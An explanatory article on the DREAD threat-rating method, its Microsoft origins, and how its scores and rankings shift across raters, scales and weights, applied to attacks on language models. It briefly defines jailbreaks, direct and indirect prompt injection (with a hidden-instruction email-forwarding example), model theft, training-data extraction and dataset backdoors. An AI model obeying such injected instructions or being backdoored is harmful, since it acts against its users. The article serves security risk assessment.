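# DREAD severity scores for attacks on large language models, and how stable the rankings are

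## What DREAD is and what a stable ranking would mean

DREAD is a method for rating how serious a computer security threat is. A rater gives the threat a number on each of five factors: the damage it could do, how reliably an attacker can reproduce the attack, how easily an attacker can exploit the weakness, how many users it affects, and how easily someone could discover it. The rater then adds or averages the five numbers to get a composite score, which determines the threat's place on a list of things to fix.

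Microsoft engineers devised DREAD in the early 2000s to rate threats to ordinary software. The company had dropped it by about 2008, partly because people rating the same threat gave it very different scores. Security researchers have since used it to rank attacks on large language models. How useful those rankings are depends on whether the order stays the same when someone else rates the attacks or the rating method changes slightly.

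### Origins at Microsoft

DREAD first reached a wide public in the second edition of *Writing Secure Code*, a programming manual by two Microsoft security specialists (Howard and LeBlanc, 2003). It appears in a chapter on threat modeling, the practice of working out in advance how someone might attack a system. The book's date varies between citations because its copyright page reads 2003, but Microsoft Press (2002) gives the publication date as 4 December 2002. In a timeline of Microsoft's methods, Adam Shostack, who ran threat modeling for the company's secure-development programme, lists DREAD among the material added since the first edition of 2001 (Shostack, 2008).

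It is less clear who created DREAD. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Microsoft DREAD Threat Classification* (2026), a textbook chapter, credits Jason Taylor of the Internet Explorer team. David LeBlanc recalled on a Microsoft blog in 2007 that DREAD came out of the security push for Visual Studio, the company's programming toolkit, but he named nobody. (During a security push, a product team stops adding features and looks for flaws.) Both accounts could be true if Taylor helped with the push, but the index of *Writing Secure Code* has no entry for him, and the Wisconsin chapter is the only source for the credit. Attributions from this period are unreliable anyway. Shostack had to correct the authorship of the 1999 Microsoft document that introduced STRIDE, DREAD's older companion.

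STRIDE is a checklist for finding threats. Its letters stand for spoofing someone's identity, tampering with data, repudiation (denying an action that nobody can then prove), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege, in which an ordinary user gains an administrator's powers. Howard's *Threat Modeling* in CODE Magazine explains these with a payroll system, where an employee reading a colleague's pay data as it crosses the network is an information-disclosure threat. A team that goes through its whole design this way ends up with a long list of threats and has to decide which to address first. DREAD was meant for ranking them. In slides for the Black Hat security conference, Howard and LeBlanc (2003) say to categorize threats with STRIDE and rank them with DREAD.

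An existing, simpler method ranked threats by multiplying the probability of an attack by the damage it would do. Meier, Mackman and colleagues (2003) describe this formula in *Threat Modeling*, a Microsoft guide to securing web applications, but warn that with a simplistic system "team members usually will not agree on ratings". They offer DREAD's five factors as a remedy. Agreement between raters was therefore part of the original case for using DREAD, rather than a standard introduced by later critics.

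Microsoft did not stop using DREAD on any single date. In July 2005 a reviewer on a Microsoft developer blog was still recommending a threat-modeling book that used it. Two years later LeBlanc conceded that neither STRIDE nor DREAD had been built with any academic rigor, though he thought the five factors were reasonable and blamed the way the book combined them. When asked what Microsoft was using by then, he said it varied, with the Office group still using the old system and some operational groups using a version with different weights. *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (Shostack, 2008) describes the company's process at the time, which had four steps (draw the system, list the threats, mitigate them, check the work) and did not include DREAD. *DREAD Threat Modeling* (2022), published by the security certification body EC-Council, attributes the abandonment to worries about subjectivity.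 The Wisconsin chapter says STRIDE superseded DREAD inside Microsoft, which is hard to believe because STRIDE is older and does a different job.

DREAD still appears outside the company, in teaching material and in research on language models. EC-Council says that small businesses, Fortune 500 companies and the military use it, and the Wisconsin chapter says that companies and government organisations do. Neither gives any evidence, so the extent of present use is unknown.

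### Scoring one flaw from start to finish

Suppose a web shop shows each order at an address that ends in the order number, and for customers who bought without an account the site never checks who is asking. Anyone who changes the number in the address bar sees a stranger's order. EC-Council's version of DREAD runs from 0 to 10 on each factor (Meier and colleagues preferred 1 to 3) and attaches a short description, or anchor, to some of the numbers. A rater might go through it like this:

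| Factor | Rating | Anchor that seems to fit |
|---|---|---|
| Damage | 8 | Attacker obtains non-sensitive data about individuals |
| Reproducibility | 10 | Very easy to reproduce |
| Exploitability | 10 | Attacker needs only a web browser |
| Affected users | 6 | Few users |
| Discoverability | 10 | Flaw is visible in the address bar |

The ratings add up to 44, and the composite score is their mean:

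(8 + 10 + 10 + 6 + 10) ÷ 5 = 8.8

The last step is to convert the number into a severity band. EC-Council bases its bands on the sum: 40 to 50 is Critical, 25 to 39 High, 11 to 24 Medium and 1 to 10 Low. The order page scores 44, so it is Critical, and the advice for that band is to fix it immediately.

A colleague could rate the same page differently without either rater misreading the scale or the flaw. Suppose the colleague classes the leak as "information disclosure", which has its own anchor at 5, and reasons that each altered address exposes one customer, for which the anchor is 2.5. The other three ratings stay at 10, so the sum falls to 37.5 and the mean to 7.5. This lowers the flaw to the High band, where the advice is to consider it for review and resolution soon.

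### The attacks that researchers now rank

The threats in the language-model studies are quite different from a leaky order page. A **jailbreak** is an input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. The attacker is usually the person using the model, and the people at risk may never have used it.

In a **prompt injection**, someone places instructions in a model's input that make it act against the wishes of its user or the company operating it. The injection is indirect when the instructions are in content the model reads during a task. For example, an assistant summarising a web page may read a hidden line telling it to forward the user's email, in which case the user is the victim.

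**Model theft** means obtaining a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), or a close copy of its abilities, without permission. A thief can take the weights file, or ask the model many questions and train an imitation on the answers. The theft first harms the developer, but a stolen copy may also lack the safeguards the developer ran around the original.

**Training-data extraction** means recovering text that a model was trained on, which can include private details of people who never agreed to be in it. Some studies call it "model extraction", which is confusing because the attacker obtains the data, not the model.

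Ranking all four attacks means comparing harm to strangers with harm to users, to a company, and to people who appear in old web pages. DREAD has one score for damage and one for affected users, and the rater has to use these two scores to describe the harm in each case.

### Scores, order and decisions

Two raters who assess the same threats might agree on the scores, on the order of the threats even if their scores differ, or on what to fix first. People often mistake evidence of one kind of agreement for evidence of another. An invented example shows how much the three can differ. Four raters score three flaws in a website: a weak password reset, an error page that reveals too much, and a photo upload that can crash the server.

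| Flaw | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password reset | 9.0 | 6.0 | 7.2 | 6.8 |
| Error page | 7.0 | 4.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Photo upload | 5.0 | 2.0 | 6.8 | 7.2 |

Ana and Ben rank the flaws in the same order, even though their scores differ by three points on every flaw, a large disagreement on a ten-point scale. Chloe and Dev's scores closely match, differing by less than 0.3 on average and never by more than 0.4, but they rank the flaws in exactly opposite orders.

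Kendall's W, a common measure of agreement between rankings, picks this up. To compute it, replace each rater's scores with ranks, add up the ranks that each threat receives, and see how widely those totals spread:

W = 12*S* ÷ (*m*²(*n*³ − *n*))

Here *m* is the number of raters, *n* the number of threats, and *S* the sum of the squared differences between each threat's rank total and the average total. For Ana and Ben the totals are 2, 4 and 6, so *S* is 8 and W is 96 ÷ 96 = 1, which is perfect agreement. For Chloe and Dev every total is 4, so *S* and W are both 0. The measure uses only ranks, so it treats a reversal between nearly tied threats the same as one between threats that every rater scored far apart.

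If one rater scores threat A above threat B by a gap *g*, and a second rater scores A lower by *a* and B lower by *b*, the second rater's gap is *g* − (*a* − *b*). The order flips when *a* − *b* is larger than *g*. Ben is harsher than Ana by the same three points throughout, so *a* − *b* is zero and the order stays the same. Chloe's gap between the password reset and the photo upload is 0.4, while Dev rates the first 0.4 lower and the second 0.4 higher. That makes *a* − *b* equal to 0.8, which is enough to reverse the order. Uniform severity or leniency therefore doesn't affect a ranking, but even a small uneven disagreement can change it when threats have similar scores.

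Whether the raters reach the same decision depends on how the team uses the scores. If the team has time for only one repair this week, Ana and Ben both pick the password reset, while Chloe picks the password reset and Dev picks the photo upload. If the team uses EC-Council's bands instead, Chloe and Dev agree, because both place all three flaws in High and would treat them with the same urgency. Ana and Ben now disagree. Ana has one Critical and two High, while Ben has one High, one Medium and one Low, none of which calls for immediate repair.

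A worked example from Meier and colleagues shows the same effect of bands. They rated two threats to a web application on their 1-to-3 scale and added the ratings. An attacker who slips database commands into a login form (SQL injection) scored 3, 3, 3, 3 and 2, totaling 14. An attacker who captures passwords by monitoring the network scored 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2, totaling 12. Both totals fall in the High band, which starts at 12, so both threats need attention as soon as possible. If a second rater swapped the totals, both threats would stay in the High band, but taking one point off the network threat would move it to Medium.

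Order can be enough when a team ranks its own list of issues, but comparing scores across lists requires that they mean the same thing from one rater to the next. Howard wrote in CODE Magazine that the way a team calculates risk is unimportant "so long as you are realistic and consistent", and an order needs only consistency within one list. A reader of LeBlanc's post argued that severities make most sense when a team rates a whole batch of issues against each other, and that scoring one issue on its own does not work. LeBlanc agreed for a planned code review but asked what happens when a single bug report comes in. The reader suggested slotting the new issue in among those already ranked. That works for a team with its own list, kept by the same people. It does not help someone who wants to compare a bare "8.8, Critical" in a published table with a threat that other people scored elsewhere.

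A ranking is stable if its order stays the same under changes that ought not to matter, such as a different rater, a reworded anchor, different factor weights, or a different set of threats on the list. When such a change makes two threats swap places, the result is a rank reversal. A swap between fortieth and forty-first place changes hardly anyone's work, but a swap across the point where the repair budget runs out changes which threat gets fixed.

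## How each of the five factors is defined and scored

DREAD's five factors have kept their names for more than twenty years, but the people who adapted the method changed what the names mean. Howard and LeBlanc rated each factor from 1 to 10 and described it in a short paragraph. Within months, Meier and colleagues cut the scale to three levels, arguing that a large scale makes it hard to rate threats consistently, and described each level. Mozilla's draft, *Security/DraftDREAD*, uses a scale from 0 to 5. EC-Council uses 0 to 10 with uneven gaps. For example, its defined damage scores jump from 5 to 8. *Securing Educational LLMs* (Zahid, Sewwandi and colleagues, 2025) scores fifty attacks on language models used in education from 0 to 10 in steps of 2.5.

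| Factor | Howard and LeBlanc (1–10) | Meier and colleagues (1–3) | Mozilla (0–5) | EC-Council (0–10) | Zahid and colleagues (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage | Extent of harm, value of the data | Control gained, sensitivity of the data | Control gained, type of data | Type of data, loss of service | Type of data, bad output, disruption |
| Reproducibility | How reliably the attack works | Whether it needs a timing window | Reliability, settings, the victim's actions | General difficulty | Number of steps, inside knowledge |
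| Exploitability | Effort, skill and access | Skill | The victim's actions, special tools | Attacker's tools and skill | Attacker's tools and skill |
| Affected users | Share of users, adjusted for numbers | Share of users, key customers | Number of platforms | Number and rank of victims | Number and rank of victims |
| Discoverability | Always 10 | How public and noticeable the flaw is | Who reported it, whether exploit code is public | Where the flaw is visible | Knowledge needed to find it |

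### Damage

The scales are furthest apart on crashes. Mozilla puts a browser crash that leaks no information at 0, the bottom of its scale. EC-Council puts the loss of access to data or an application at 10, the top of its own. Microsoft's *Threat modeling for drivers*, a guide for people who write the software connecting hardware to Windows, gives an 8 to an attack that stops a device working for a while but destroys nothing. (Microsoft's driver documentation was still teaching DREAD in late 2024.)

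These differences can be reasonably defended. LeBlanc said in his 2007 post that a rater has to judge damage in the context of the product. Any crash is probably bad for a server that thousands of people depend on, whereas a crash in Notepad that an attacker can't use for anything else is barely a vulnerability. But then an 8 from a team that makes servers and an 8 from a team that makes browsers don't represent the same amount of harm.

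EC-Council's damage scale has no anchor for sensitive data. A rater scoring a leak of medical records can use the general anchor for information disclosure, which at 5 is lower than the 8 for non-sensitive user data, or make up a higher number. Zahid and colleagues put non-sensitive data at 2.5 and personal information at 7.5. A leak of non-sensitive user data therefore scores 5.5 points higher on EC-Council's ten-point scale than on theirs, which changes the composite score by 1.1 even if the other four ratings are identical.

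Another approach is to measure how much data the attacker reaches. *OSSA Metrics*, a draft method for scoring flaws in the OpenStack cloud software, gives 3 when an attack compromises one user's data, 5 for all the data of one customer organisation, and 7 for every customer's data. These anchors are easier to apply than EC-Council's, but they include the number of victims in the damage rating, and DREAD counts the victims again under affected users. Zahid and colleagues acknowledge that the two factors are similar and try to separate them by considering only the number and type of people under affected users.

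Language models can also do harm by producing bad output, and the older scales have no anchor for this. Zahid and colleagues put biased, faulty or misleading output at 5 and disinformation, which they associate with reputational damage, at 10. A rater could give the same false answer a 5 when considering only the answer itself, or a 10 when considering what happens once people believe it. Zahid and colleagues also rate privilege escalation at 7.5, although Howard and LeBlanc say it is usually a 10.

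### Reproducibility

Howard and LeBlanc used reproducibility to mean reliability. A bug that works every time scores 10, and one that depends on two events happening in exactly the right order scores lower because it might work only now and then. Meier and colleagues kept this meaning, giving their top rating to an attack that works every time and their middle rating to one that works only within a certain time window. LeBlanc later renamed the factor "reliability" and narrowed it to how well an attack works once someone has triggered it, so everything needed to launch the attack belongs under exploitability.

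Zahid and colleagues depart from this in their education study. They give a 10 to an attack that takes a single step or needs no internal knowledge of the model, a 7.5 to one that takes several steps but needs no internal knowledge, and a 5 to one that takes several steps and needs internal knowledge. An attack that takes several steps and needs no internal knowledge therefore meets the criteria for both a 10 and a 7.5. They give their "multi-step jailbreak" a 10.

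The number of steps in an attack is a poor measure of its reliability against a language model, because the model can refuse a prompt on one attempt and answer it fully on the next. A one-line jailbreak that works once in fifty tries would get a 10 for its single step but a very low score for reliability. Low reliability matters less to someone typing into a chatbot, who can easily try again, than to someone who has hidden an instruction in an email and may get only one chance before the recipient notices.

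### Exploitability

Howard and LeBlanc score an attack that a novice programmer can mount from a home computer as a 10, and one that would cost a national government $100 million as probably a 1. They also tell raters to consider the access an attacker needs, so an anonymous attacker on the internet scores higher than someone who must already have strong credentials on the machine. The book has no rule for scoring an attack that may need no skill but requires a hard-to-get password, such as a disgruntled administrator stealing a company's data.

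Later scales differ in how they score attacks that use ready-made tools. EC-Council gives "available attack tools" a 5 and reserves 10 for attacks that need only a web browser. Zahid and colleagues give a 10 to attacks that use available tools. A jailbreak script that anyone can download could therefore score a 5 or a 10. Mozilla bases its rating mostly on what the victim has to do, and gives its top rating to attacks in which the victim does nothing beyond ordinary browsing.

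The rating can also change from one customer to another. LeBlanc's example was a flaw that an attacker could use only after logging in remotely as an ordinary user. He thought it nearly useless against home computers, because most had firewalls or blank administrator passwords that did not work over a network. On a corporate network, where many people have accounts, logging in this way could be very easy.

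### Affected users

The original scale scores affected users by percentage. An attack that affects 91 to 100 percent of users gets a 10, and one that affects up to 10 percent gets a 1. Howard and LeBlanc warn raters to consider absolute numbers too, because one percent of 100 million users is still a lot of people. An attack on those million people would get a 1 by percentage alone, and Howard and LeBlanc leave raters to decide how far to raise it.

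This judgment can change a threat's rank, as one of the book's examples shows. The book scores six threats to a payroll system, including an attacker gaining full control of the web server. It rates that threat's affected users at 1 because only one server is affected, but adds that one could argue everyone might be affected. Changing the 1 to a 10 raises the composite score from 5.0 to 6.8. That would move the threat from last place to above an attack in which someone impersonates the server, which scored 6.4.

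Other scales count platforms or take users' roles into account. Mozilla gives 1 to a flaw on a single minority platform and 5 to one on all platforms or the majority platform. EC-Council gives 6 to "few users" but 8 to administrators. Zahid and colleagues give 5 to a group of users and 7.5 to administrators or senior managers, even if the attack affects only one of them, because such attacks could go on to affect many others. An attack on one university manager therefore scores higher on this factor than an attack on a whole research team. When an attack could affect different numbers of people, the study uses the highest rating that could apply. It gives 39 of its 50 attacks a 7.5 or a 10, so this factor does little to distinguish them.

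Even a simple scale doesn't guarantee consistent ratings. OpenStack's anchors are 5 for users of one project and 10 for all users. In its own worked examples, a flaw affecting "all Nova API users" gets a 4, while a flaw affecting only the users on a single machine gets a 6. (Nova is the part of OpenStack that runs virtual computers.)

### Discoverability

Discoverability has caused the most argument. Howard and LeBlanc called it probably the hardest factor to determine and gave every threat a 10, on the assumption that someone will eventually take advantage of any weakness. OpenStack does the same by convention, even for privately reported flaws. A fixed 10 adds two points to every composite score, so it can't change the order within a list. But it makes the scores look more serious, since the least dangerous threat possible on a 1-to-10 scale would still score 2.8. It also makes them hard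 to compare with scores from a study that rates discoverability separately for each threat.

People who do rate discoverability define it differently. Meier and colleagues consider partly how noticeable the flaw is and partly whether published information explains the attack. Mozilla gives 1 to a flaw that its own staff found with specialist tools and outsiders are unlikely to reproduce, 3 to one that an outsider reported, and 5 if exploit code is public. Microsoft's driver guidance uses a much broader definition, the likelihood that someone will exploit the threat. An attacker may know about a flaw and ignore it because it is difficult to use or not worth the trouble, so a rater estimating that likelihood has to consider exploitability and damage again. Zahid and colleagues first define the factor as the likelihood of exploitation and later as the ease of discovering a vulnerability, and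 their anchors follow the second definition.

The definition of discoverability matters especially for attacks on language models, because researchers usually learn about them from publications. The fifty attacks in the education study came from a literature review and other published material. If discoverability means that published information explains the attack, all fifty deserve a top rating. The study gives a 10 to only twenty of them and a 5 to seventeen. This is defensible, since an attacker who has read about a general technique still doesn't know whether a particular university's chatbot is vulnerable to it.

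LeBlanc suggested a compromise on discoverability. He considered the rating a guess that could change overnight if someone published the flaw, so a low rating shouldn't reassure anyone, but he thought a high one was a good reason for alarm. His revised method leaves discoverability out of the severity score and uses it, along with exploitability, to raise a flaw's priority for repair. This keeps useful information about whether attackers already know about the flaw, which is lost when discoverability is fixed at 10.

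### Counting ease of attack more than once

Zahid and colleagues describe DREAD's criteria as independent and "not correlated with each other". LeBlanc made a similar claim about his revised definitions, in which exploitability covers what it takes to trigger an attack and reliability covers what happens afterwards. The claim is plausible for LeBlanc's definitions but much harder to believe of the ratings in the education study.

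Reproducibility and exploitability have the same rating for 33 of the study's fifty attacks and are at most one step apart for 48. About 17 matches would be expected by chance. The linear correlation between the two ratings is about 0.67. Exploitability also matches discoverability for 34 attacks, and all three ratings are equal for 24.

A correlation doesn't prove that two factors measure the same thing, because attacks that take little skill might also happen to work reliably. Here, though, the study's explanations suggest that the same judgment is behind several scores. Zahid and colleagues say ransomware is hard to reproduce, exploit and discover because it is technically sophisticated, and they give it a 5 on all three factors. Howard and LeBlanc similarly rate the payroll server attack 2 for both reproducibility and exploitability, in both cases because the attacker would first need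 to find a flaw in the web server. Four of the six threats in their example have equal ratings on these two factors.

The scoring anchors for reproducibility and exploitability overlap. OpenStack gives its top rating on both factors only to attacks that need nothing more than a web browser, though for reproducibility the attack must also work reliably. Mozilla's scores for both factors take into account how much the victim has to do.

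When reproducibility and exploitability both measure ease of attack, the composite score becomes:

(damage + 2 × ease + affected users + discoverability) ÷ 5

Ease accounts for 40 percent of the weight and damage for 20 percent. If discoverability also measures ease, its share rises to 60 percent. These weights are a side effect of counting all five factors equally when some of them measure the same thing.

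Ransomware, for example, has a composite of 7.0 in the education study. Zahid and colleagues note that criminals can now rent ransomware as a service, which lowers the skill required, and suggest raising reproducibility from 5 to 10 to reflect this. They say the composite would then be 9.5, which is Critical. But raising one rating by five points adds only one point to the mean, giving 8.0, which is still High. By the study's own definitions, skill belongs under exploitability. If a rater raises both factors for the same change, the composite is 9.0 and ransomware becomes Critical.

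Double counting can also change the order. The study scores model theft at 7.0 and a dataset backdoor, in which an attacker plants a hidden trigger in training data, at 7.5. Model theft has much higher ratings for damage and affected users, but the backdoor is easier to carry out. Averaging reproducibility and exploitability into one factor, and weighting the resulting four factors equally, raises model theft to 7.5 and lowers the backdoor to about 7.2.

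### One attack on three scales

Reading unencrypted network traffic is a useful test because several authors have rated it. Howard and LeBlanc rate a hypothetical case in which an attacker reads payroll data this way at 8, 10, 7, 10 and 10, in DREAD order. Meier and colleagues rate the same attack at 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2 in the example described earlier, where the attacker steals login credentials.

A third scale comes from OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes guidance on web security. In-Portal's *Threat Risk Modeling*, a wiki page from an open-source project for building websites, reproduces the scale's anchors. Read literally, they give the credential theft a 5 on every factor, because it compromises individual users' data, takes one or two steps, uses available tools and affects some users, and because an attacker could find it by monitoring network traffic.

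Subtracting the lowest possible rating, dividing by the difference between the highest and lowest possible ratings, and multiplying by 10 puts the three sets of ratings on a common scale from 0 to 10. Only dividing each rating by the maximum would be misleading, because the lowest rating on a 1-to-3 scale would become 3.3 instead of 0.

| Factor | Howard and LeBlanc | Meier and colleagues | OWASP anchors, read literally |
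|---|---|---|---|
| Damage | 7.8 | 10 | 5 |
| Reproducibility | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Exploitability | 6.7 | 5 | 5 |
| Affected users | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Discoverability | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| **Composite score** | **8.9** | **7.0** | **5.0** |

Most of the gap between the first two columns comes from affected users and discoverability, which each add a full point to Howard and LeBlanc's composite. Howard and LeBlanc assume that the attack affects everyone and that someone will discover it, while Meier and colleagues use their middle rating for both. Damage and exploitability also differ, but those differences nearly cancel out. The conversion requires assuming that the middle of a three-level scale is worth exactly half of the top.

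In-Portal's own ratings for the credential theft on the OWASP scale come to 7.0, the same as the converted score from Meier and colleagues. The two sets of ratings match on every factor, as they do for SQL injection. The match is probably a result of copying rather than real agreement between the scales. In-Portal's numbers are what one would get by changing every 3 in the older ratings to a 10 and every 2 to a 5, without checking the new anchors. The OWASP anchor for a damage rating of 10 is the complete destruction of a system or its data, which capturing a password doesn't do.

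## How five ratings become one rank, and when the rank reverses

Once a rater has chosen the five ratings, a weighted mean turns them into a composite score. If *r*₁ to *r*₅ are the ratings in DREAD order and *w*₁ to *w*₅ are the weights of the factors, the score is:

(*w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + *w*₃*r*₃ + *w*₄*r*₄ + *w*₅*r*₅) ÷ (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + *w*₃ + *w*₄ + *w*₅)

Ordinary DREAD gives every factor a weight of 1, which makes the score a plain average. A team that considers damage twice as important as any other factor would set *w*₁ to 2 and divide by 6.

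A threat with ratings *r* ranks above a threat with ratings *s* if:

*w*₁(*r*₁ − *s*₁) + *w*₂(*r*₂ − *s*₂) + *w*₃(*r*₃ − *s*₃) + *w*₄(*r*₄ − *s*₄) + *w*₅(*r*₅ − *s*₅) > 0

Each bracket is the difference between the two threats' ratings on one factor. If some brackets are positive and others negative, which threat ranks higher depends on the weights. Most of the examples below come from eight of the fifty attacks that Zahid and colleagues scored for education.

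| Attack | Damage | Reproducibility | Exploitability | Affected users | Discoverability | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step jailbreak | 10 | 10 | 7.5 | 10 | 7.5 | 9.0 |
| Direct injection | 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9.0 |
| Attribute inference | 2.5 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 8.5 |
| Training-data extraction | 7.5 | 10 | 10 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 8.5 |
| Indirect prompting | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 10 | 7.5 | 8.0 |
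| Dataset backdoor | 5 | 10 | 7.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| Model theft | 10 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 7.0 |
| Token-level jailbreak | 5 | 5 | 5 | 7.5 | 5 | 5.5 |

In attribute inference, an attacker works out private facts about people from a model's answers. The study scores five kinds of prompt injection, including direct injection and indirect prompting. A token-level jailbreak manipulates tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes.

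### Equal steps and trade-offs

Averaging the ratings assumes that equal steps in a rating matter equally. On the education study's damage scale, going from a leak of non-sensitive data (2.5) to misleading output (5) adds as much to the score as going from a data breach (7.5) to the disruption of a university's operations (10). Zahid and colleagues explain what each rating means, but not why the ratings are evenly spaced.

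Averaging also lets a high rating on one factor make up for a low rating on another. Attribute inference has the lowest damage rating of all fifty attacks, but it still scores 8.5, half a point below Critical, because it has a 10 on each of the other four factors. A team might accept this if it worries most about attacks that anyone can carry out, but not if it worries most about the worst possible outcome.

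Ratings like these are usually ordinal, meaning the numbers give an order but not the size of the gaps between them. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, compares them with school grades and places in a race. Adding and subtracting require a scale with equal steps, such as temperature in degrees Celsius. Multiplying also requires a true zero, which weight has. Krisper points out that nobody would multiply the words "high risk" by "low severity", but the same operation looks reasonable once numbers replace the words.

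Replacing the ratings with other numbers in the same order can change the ranking, although it should not if the ratings only give an order. In the education study, denial of service (overloading a model so that others can't use it) has ratings of 10, 7.5, 7.5, 10 and 7.5, for a mean of 8.5. Dataset poisoning (putting bad data into a training set) has ratings of 5, 10, 10, 5 and 10, for a mean of 8.0.

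Suppose that each step up the scale is really *k* times as serious as the step below. The ratings 2.5, 5, 7.5 and 10 then become 1, *k*, *k*² and *k*³. Denial of service totals 2*k*³ + 3*k*² and dataset poisoning totals 3*k*³ + 2*k*, so the gap between them is:

(2*k*³ + 3*k*²) − (3*k*³ + 2*k*) = *k*(*k* − 1)(2 − *k*)

Denial of service ranks above dataset poisoning when *k* is between 1 and 2. The two attacks tie when *k* is 2, meaning each step is a doubling, and dataset poisoning ranks higher when *k* is above 2. Steps this large are plausible for damage. Krisper notes that scales for injuries are very often logarithmic, as are scales for amounts that range from small to very large.

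### What engineers found with similar scores

Engineers have had the same problem with the risk priority number, a score that car makers and other manufacturers use to decide which fault to work on. A team rates each fault from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiplies the three ratings. In *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers*, Wheeler (2011) counts 1,000 possible sets of ratings but only 120 possible products, so very different faults get the same score. For example, a dangerous failure that happens without warning in about one vehicle in three can score 360 if inspectors have a fair chance of catching it at the design stage. An equally common flaw in a car's fit and finish can also score 360 if nobody can catch it at that stage.

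DREAD's mean produces similar ties. The fifty attacks in the education study have only eight different composite scores. Ten attacks score 8.5, including attribute inference, which has a damage rating of 2.5, and denial of service, which has a damage rating of 10.

Wheeler's alternative sorts faults by severity, breaks ties by likelihood, and breaks remaining ties by difficulty of detection. This needs no arithmetic, so ordinal ratings are enough. One of Wheeler's readers objected that a fault rated 7, 9 and 9 would then rank below one rated 8, 1 and 1. Similarly, sorting DREAD ratings by damage first would put every attack with a damage rating of 10 above every attack with a 7.5, however difficult the attack rated 10 was to carry out. Sorting removes the assumption of equal steps between ratings, but also rules out trade-offs most people would want to make.

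Risk matrices have been studied more thoroughly. A risk matrix is a grid that converts a frequency rating and a severity rating into a priority such as Medium or High. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, sometimes less than 10 percent. Krisper retells one of Cox's examples, which uses a matrix from an American military standard. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. The matrix rates the first leak Medium and the second High, although the first spills more fuel, 52.5 pounds a week.

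Cox also found that a matrix can do worse than choosing at random when frequency and severity are negatively correlated. This result doesn't directly apply to DREAD, which uses a mean instead of a matrix. But the education study's ratings have a similar negative correlation, about −0.47, between damage and the average of reproducibility, exploitability and discoverability. The more damaging attacks tend to be harder to carry out, so many comparisons between attacks depend on how much weight damage is given relative to ease.

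### How much each factor influences the ranking

Equal weights don't give factors equal influence. *Ratings and rankings* (2011), a paper on indices that combine several measures, proposes calculating a factor's influence as the expected drop in the variance of the composite scores if that factor were held constant.

For the fifty attacks, this calculation gives about 58 percent for reproducibility, 56 percent for exploitability, 52 percent for discoverability, 13 percent for affected users and 5 percent for damage. The figures add up to more than 100 percent because the factors are correlated. The formula gives each factor a weight of 20 percent.

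The low figure for damage means that an attack's damage rating barely predicts its rank. The nine attacks with a damage rating of 10 average a composite score of 7.7, and the eighteen with a rating of 5 average 7.4. Damage adds to each score, but the more harmful attacks lose about as much on the three factors related to ease. A different list of threats could give damage much more influence under the same formula.

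### Reversals from changing the weights

Attribute inference scores 8.5 and model theft 7.0, a large gap by the standards of this study. If damage has weight *w* and the other four factors keep a weight of 1, the two weighted sums are:

- attribute inference: 2.5*w* + 40
- model theft: 10*w* + 25

They are equal when 7.5*w* = 15, so the attacks tie when *w* is 2 and reverse above that.

| Weight of damage | Attribute inference | Model theft |
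|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.5 | 7.0 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

Giving damage a weight of 2 makes it one third of the total, which is not an extreme choice. LeBlanc says some groups at Microsoft used their own weights for DREAD, so two teams could agree on all ten ratings and still disagree about which attack is worse.

The treatment of discoverability can also reverse two attacks. The dataset backdoor scores 7.5 and beats model theft at 7.0, but half of its lead in discoverability is enough to account for the whole difference. Without that factor, the order changes:

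| Treatment of discoverability | Dataset backdoor | Model theft |
|---|---|---|
| Rated separately for each attack | 7.5 | 7.0 |
| Fixed at 10 | 7.5 | 8.0 |
| Left out | 6.9 | 7.5 |

Fixing discoverability at 10, as Howard and LeBlanc did, always gives the same ranking as leaving it out, as LeBlanc did later. Either way, model theft ranks first. The backdoor ranks first only if a team rates discoverability for each attack, as Zahid and colleagues did. The two attacks tie when discoverability has half the weight of the other factors.

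### Dominance

Some pairs of attacks keep the same order whatever positive weights the five factors are given. The multi-step jailbreak matches model theft on damage and affected users, and scores 5 points higher on reproducibility and 2.5 points higher on both exploitability and discoverability. Because it never scores lower on any factor, it ranks above model theft under any set of positive weights.

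Dominance also means that the steps on each factor's scale don't have to be equal. If someone replaces the numbers on any scale with others in the same order, the jailbreak still rates at least as high as model theft on every factor, so ordinal ratings are enough to rank it higher. But the ratings still have to be right. If a rater gave the jailbreak a 7.5 for damage, model theft would be ahead on that factor and the jailbreak would no longer dominate.

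To test a whole table, one can compare every pair of threats and count how many have a dominant member. The eight attacks above form 28 pairs, and only nine of them do:

- The multi-step jailbreak dominates indirect prompting, model theft and the token-level jailbreak.
- Direct injection dominates attribute inference, the dataset backdoor and the token-level jailbreak.
- Indirect prompting, training-data extraction and model theft each dominate the token-level jailbreak.

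In the other 19 pairs, each attack is ahead on at least one factor, so either could rank higher depending on the choice of positive weights. Five of the nine dominated pairs involve the token-level jailbreak, the lowest-scoring attack of the eight. The ratings alone are enough to identify what belongs near the bottom of the list, but much of the order above it depends on the weights.

### Testing a limited range of weights

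Dominance is a strict test because the comparison must hold even under absurd weights, such as making damage a thousand times as important as everything else. Foster, McGillivray and Seth use a more flexible test in *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices*, treating a comparison as robust if no set of weights within a chosen range reverses it.

For example, a team might decide that no factor should count more than twice as much as any other. To look for a reversal, it can give a weight of 2 to every factor on which the lower-scoring attack is ahead and a weight of 1 to the rest. These weights favor the lower-scoring attack as much as the limit allows, so if that attack still doesn't move ahead, no other allowed weights will reverse the pair.

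Of the 28 pairs, 22 pass this test, although four of them tie at the most extreme weights. (Attribute inference and model theft are one of these four.) Two of the remaining six pairs already tie at equal weights. The other four can reverse:

- multi-step jailbreak and attribute inference
- attribute inference and indirect prompting
- indirect prompting and dataset backdoor
- dataset backdoor and model theft

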